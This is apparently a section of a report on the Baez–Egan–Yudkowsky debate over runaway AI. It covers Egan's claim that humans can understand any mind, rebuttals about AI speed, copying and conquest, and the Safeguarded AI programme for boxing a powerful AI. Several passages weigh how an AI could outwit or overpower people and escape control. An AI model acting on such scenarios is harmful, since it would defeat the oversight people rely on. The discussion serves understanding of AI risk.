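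A user called Carl answered XiXiDu's worry more directly, saying that the heavy demands were a separate issue because anyone who can save thousands of lives by donating to public health in poor countries faces a similar problem. Carl argued that nuclear war and engineered pandemics raise the stakes by many orders of magnitude if future people count, and that AI may raise them further, but that the kind of demand is the same. Most members of Giving What We Can, who care a lot about global health, had not dropped their families, books and other projects. Carl advised XiXiDu to compromise between competing desires and do both things well.

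One user was unconvinced, and compared the demand to being told to give up candy now for far more candy after the singularity. The user argued that there would always be another singularity with even more candy to wait for, so no one would ever eat any. Someone else replied that people are inefficient engines who need sleep and candy to keep running, and that the point of preventing disaster was to protect such pleasures.

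Carl's reply also deals with Egan's kidney. Egan already gave money to Médecins Sans Frontières, though much less than the $100,000 the LessWrong user had asked him about, and nobody would conclude from the size of his gifts that the charity does no good. People regularly give less than their beliefs seem to require. There is better evidence for the demands of global poverty, though. A donor to a clinic can find out whether it treated anyone, but a donor to Friendly AI in 2011 had no similar check.

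Egan planned to spend a week or two looking for a tropical medicine project that the $100,000 could really help, and to give the money to Médecins Sans Frontières if he found none. This is marginal reasoning of the kind Yudkowsky recommended. Egan expected AI research to bring some benefits eventually, but thought $100,000 would make a negligible difference to them. In *John Baez on Charity*, Baez says that if forced to choose, he would probably pick Médecins Sans Frontières too. It seemed to accomplish what it set out to do, it was open about its finances, and he thought it was easy to argue that its work was good.

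A reader of that post objected that donors need to know how good openness is, not how much other people value it. Similarly, agreement between two friends is a weak argument for choosing a charity. But even the user who had given Baez two options wouldn't have recommended giving the Singularity Institute another $100,000. It already received about $500,000 a year, and the user saw no reason to expect that it needed more.

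### Baez on AI since then

Baez kept following Yudkowsky's field. In December 2013, MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) held a workshop on logic and probability that covered the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* recommends a blog post by Baez as an introduction to the workshop's two main themes.

Baez has avoided working on AI. In *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), he said this was because he instinctively dislikes hot topics and because AI was mainly making rich and powerful people richer and more powerful. He was still glad that the British research agency ARIA was spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, wants to keep a powerful AI in a box that releases only answers that pass a check. Dalrymple leaves the AI's design to others and works on the box, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted the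 AI to prove its own changes safe. Baez thought good mathematicians would improve the programme's chances, but he was "generally pessimistic" because safety seemed to be getting less priority than the race to develop AI.

That August, 50 category theorists and software engineers met in Bristol to work on the programme. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) said he had decided not to take part, although his mathematics for building large systems out of smaller ones had helped inspire one of the programme's frameworks. A commenter named Colin Rust argued that people who aim at safety are more likely to promote it than people who aim at capabilities, even if their results can serve both. Baez agreed, but pointed out that mathematicians could also stay out of AI altogether. He was wavering between steering powerful mathematics towards good uses and avoiding it where the harm might be large.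 Developing it and leaving its uses to history seemed to him to be wilfully evading responsibility. Yet if he did only safe and beautiful things, such as the mathematics of music, he would feel he was "shirking my responsibility".

By November the programme was holding a week-long meeting ten minutes' walk from him in Edinburgh. In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), he wrote that he had stayed out by choice and was "happier just watching".

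In March 2026, Moby-Dick (2026) returned to the old problem of self-modification in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, asking how to stop a system that can rewrite its own code from deleting its ethical rules. Baez recommended Safeguarded AI, which was about telling an AI exactly what you want and checking that it does exactly that, but he added that it was "not exactly about" alignment.

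In June, Baez regretted some omissions from an interview with Micah Zarin, who was afraid that AI would make a career in mathematics pointless. Baez felt he should have stressed that AI wastes energy, that companies hope to use it to lay people off and that oligarchs are using it to extract money from everyone. He wrote in Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026) that the real danger was AI becoming "too evil", most likely because of the oligarchs, corporations and governments behind it. Yudkowsky worried in 2011 that the builders of a self-improving machine would fail to give it good goals or to keep those goals stable. Solving that problem would not protect against builders who wanted the machine to do harm.

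## Why did Egan think runaway AI so unlikely?

In his comments on Azimuth, Egan called the disasters "immensely unlikely" without saying why. He had given his reasons in 2008, in an interview with the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford and in a long argument on Blackford's blog.

Egan was open to the idea of machine minds. In January 1998, a few months after his interview with Farr, he told Marisa O'Keeffe of the online magazine *noise!* that he was "fairly sure" there would be conscious software in his lifetime. In *Diaspora*, the novel he had just published, most of human civilization has moved inside computers. His main worry about conscious software was what people might do to it. He feared that researchers could create it without realizing and make it suffer a lot, perhaps while replacing animal experiments with simulations.

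### The threshold claim

The magazine *Aurealis* published the interview in 2009, and Blackford posted part of it on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Blackford had asked about the ways science has undermined human exceptionalism since Copernicus. Egan thought this process had a limit. He said humans had "already crossed a threshold" that puts them on an equal footing with any other being who has mastered abstract reasoning. This report calls his view the threshold claim, meaning that humans can in principle understand whatever any other mind can.

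Egan drew an analogy with Turing completeness. A computer is Turing complete if it can perform a few basic operations, such as reading a symbol, writing one, and choosing the next step according to what it has read. Given enough memory, it can do any calculation that any other computer can do, because a programmer can make it imitate the other machine step by step. Egan said his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. If the iMac were 1,000 times faster (an invented figure), the Amiga would take about six weeks to do an hour of the iMac's work.

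Egan suspected that "something broadly similar" is true of minds. Other beings might think faster or have more facts available, but they would be using the same general-purpose tools. If humans ever met billion-year-old aliens, they could understand whatever the aliens had to say, given enough patience and "a very large notebook".

The mathematics doesn't prove this suspicion. Turing completeness concerns the ability to carry out steps. A clerk with enough paper could follow a theorem-proving program one instruction at a time without learning any mathematics, and a human might simulate an alien's brain on paper without understanding the alien.

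Readers of Blackford's post found other problems. One pointed out that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, yet Rybka is about 400 rating points stronger and should score about ten points in every eleven games between them. Chessmaster's computer could run Rybka, but that doesn't help Chessmaster. The reader also saw little use in being able to understand all of the physicist Edward Witten's thoughts given unlimited time, since the reader's time was quite limited.

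Another reader objected that earthworms have neurons too, so by Egan's argument they should be able to understand us. Egan can answer that earthworms haven't mastered abstract reasoning. But there might be a further threshold that humans haven't crossed, and the analogy with computers is a weak reason to rule it out. A third reader thought that understanding something complicated requires holding many parts of it in mind at once. A notebook can store the parts, but a person still has to look at them a few at a time.

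One reader supported Egan by citing the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued against the idea that two groups of thinkers could have concepts so different that neither could translate the other's. On that view, if aliens think at all, people can eventually work out what they think.

The threshold claim is most plausible for ideas that somebody is willing to explain. Mathematicians often follow proofs they could not have found themselves. Egan's aliens are willing to explain their ideas and to wait while humans fill the notebook, but an AI trying to outwit people would do neither.

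### From understanding to safety

The threshold claim doesn't establish whether AI is dangerous. Egan needed a further argument for that, and he seems to have supplied it in April 2008, during a debate on Blackford's blog. The debate began over the label "transhumanism". Blackford accepted the core idea but wondered whether the label had picked up too much baggage. In *On the baggage of transhumanism*, Blackford (2009) recalled that Egan had argued from a worldview very close to his own but had strongly discouraged the label. Egan called it "a useful filter to identify crackpots" and advised anyone who didn't want to sink with the "drooling sub-Nietzschean mob" to find a better name.

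The discussion grew to 185 comments, and according to a LessWrong user in *What To Do*, Egan argued for his key intuition only in his last few comments. The user took him to be imagining that humans could always get whatever "insentient software tools" they needed to keep up with the AIs of the day, and considered this hypothetical completely irrelevant. Egan may have put the point more carefully than this critic did. Another user found Egan's last comments fairly innocuous.

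Together with the interview, this suggests the following argument:

1. Humans have mastered abstract reasoning.
2. Every mind that has done so uses the same basic tools, so an AI could not have ideas that humans are unable in principle to understand.
3. An AI's remaining advantages would be speed, memory and a greater store of facts.
4. Humans can get those advantages too, from software that isn't sentient.
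5. Humans with such software could therefore keep up with any AI.
6. So it is immensely unlikely that an AI would overpower humanity.

The first three steps come from the interview, and the next two from the critic's summary. The last is a reconstruction of how Egan might have reached the low estimate he gave on Azimuth.

The weak point is the inference that because humans could do something, they would do it in time. Someone who would need ten years of study to understand a plan has no defence against it today. The right people also need to have the tools in step 4 before they need to use them. The critic complained that Egan's humans "somehow magically and reliably" manage this.

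Even good tools are hard to use both quickly and safely. Suppose a company uses fast software to defend its network against an AI. If an employee has to approve every move, the defence is only as fast as the employee. If the software chooses its own moves, the company is relying on a powerful machine to act alone, and needs to know what that machine will try to do. Yudkowsky was working on a version of that problem. His argument about machines that maximize expected utility doesn't require them to be conscious, so it doesn't matter that the software isn't sentient.

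Egan's argument works better if AI improves gradually and the improvements spread, because a dangerous new system would then face many people whose tools are only slightly worse. But an intelligence explosion would put one system far ahead before anyone else had comparable tools. Step 5 assumes this won't happen, so it can't be a reason to think an explosion is unlikely.

### Speed and copies

One user in *What To Do* didn't see how Egan's view of minds, even if correct, ruled out an explosion. The user argued that AIs might be millions of times faster than humans. They could also copy themselves, which would save most of the time that people spend on training, coordinate better than any human group, and reach peak ability in every field. The user pointed out that growth rates changed enormously in the Industrial Revolution, although human brains hadn't changed.

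In Week 311, Yudkowsky described a million-fold speed-up, which would fit a subjective year into every 31 seconds and illustrates what speed alone would mean. The table also shows a much smaller speed-up.

| While a human spends | At 1,000 times human speed, the AI has | At 1,000,000 times human speed, the AI has |
|---|---|---|
| One minute reading a message | 17 hours | 2 years |
| Eight hours asleep | 11 months | 900 years |
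| One week on holiday | 19 years | 19,000 years |

Copying multiplies this advantage. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to train, but a trained program can run on another machine as soon as the file has transferred. If a company ran 10,000 copies of a good researcher at 100 times human speed, it would get a million researcher-years of thinking every year, even if no copy ever had an idea that a human couldn't understand.

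Egan had already admitted that his Amiga can't respond to events in real time. This exception matters because a contest between humans and an AI would take place in real time. Another user thought it strange that Egan had missed this, because some of his stories contain civilizations that others can't reach purely because they run at a different speed.

Still, the million-fold figure is Yudkowsky's estimate of what physics allows, and he didn't claim that anyone knew how to build such a mind. Fast thinking also doesn't speed up the rest of the world. If a chemistry experiment takes a week, the fastest mind in the table would wait 19,000 subjective years for the result. An AI that needed new factories or laboratory results would therefore give people more time to react than the table suggests. The reply shows that the threshold claim offers no protection against an intelligence explosion,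 but it doesn't establish how likely one is.

A user in *Greg Egan and the SIAI?* wrote that Egan should try telling his theory to the Aztecs or, better yet, to the inhabitants of Hispaniola, the Caribbean island that Columbus reached in 1492. Both peoples had the same kind of minds as the Spanish and could in principle have learned to make steel and ocean-going ships, but the Spanish didn't wait for them to do it. The conquests are a poor model of what an AI would do, because disease killed many of the inhabitants and the Spanish had local allies in Mexico. But they do show that people can lose everything to conquerors whose capacity to understand is no greater than their own.

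### Limits on algorithms

Another sceptic in *What To Do* made an argument that doesn't depend on Egan's view of minds. A self-improving AI would look for faster algorithms, but there seem to be limits to how much faster they can get. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which would mean that a large family of practical problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, has no fast general solution. For some other common tasks, programmers already have methods close to the best possible. The sceptic concluded that an AI on ordinary computers would have to improve its hardware too, which would be difficult without a lot of human cooperation.

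Others replied that an approximate solution is often good enough. They also said that humans were far better than the AI of 2011 at many skills, and that nobody had shown programs were near a limit in those skills. One of them estimated that the whole field of AI was about half a million hours old, which is half an hour at a million times human speed. This person allowed a few hours or weeks for similar progress, provided that the slow part had been researchers' thinking and not their computers. The sceptic still thought the limits made an explosion much less likely, though not impossible.

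One of the sceptic's examples was the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. It has since turned out to have more room for improvement than the sceptic thought, though the sceptic was right that there is a limit. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer than the standard n log n steps. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026), by Andreas Maier, describes a machine-checked proof OpenAI produced in November that, in the usual mathematical model, the best possible number is about n times the square root of log n. For a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method needs perhaps a quarter as many steps, ignoring constant factors.

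### AI in 2026 and Egan's later views

The most famous recent result fits the threshold claim. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI, Claude. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Someone reading a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years to read it. But Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), also confirmed a version with 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in under a month. Reading every line is not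 the same as understanding the proof, but nothing about it suggests a kind of mathematics that humans can't understand. Still, mathematicians had not found a proof in 167 years, so the ability to understand something in principle is a poor guide to whether humans or an AI will discover it first. The proof also doesn't show whether an AI could improve itself explosively, or whether it would use its abilities against people.

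Egan had a low opinion of those who warn about AI before he commented to Baez, and he kept it afterwards. *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* quotes his novel *Zendegi* (2010). In the novel, the "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project" hopes to build an AI that designs ever better successors until, perhaps within hours, a being of "truly God-like powers" emerges. A billionaire leaves his fortune to the project, which turns five billion dollars into "padded salaries and empty verbiage".

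He also doubted much more modest kinds of AI. On his website in 2016, after Google had repeatedly presented photographs of other people as him, he called it laughable that it would ever be able to use its "AI" to make sense of information on the web. That prediction was wrong, but it was about one company's technology, and the threshold claim doesn't depend on it.

Egan's story "Death and the Gorgon" appeared in *Asimov's* in early 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use. A deputy in the story treats the police department's chatbot as a friend, with bad results, and a charity concerned with the far future turns out to be a front for contract killings. The narrator describes web forums whose users calculate the likelihood and harm of implausible scenarios from "numbers they'd plucked out of the air". Egan had told Baez almost exactly the same thing about Yudkowsky and Bostrom in 2011.
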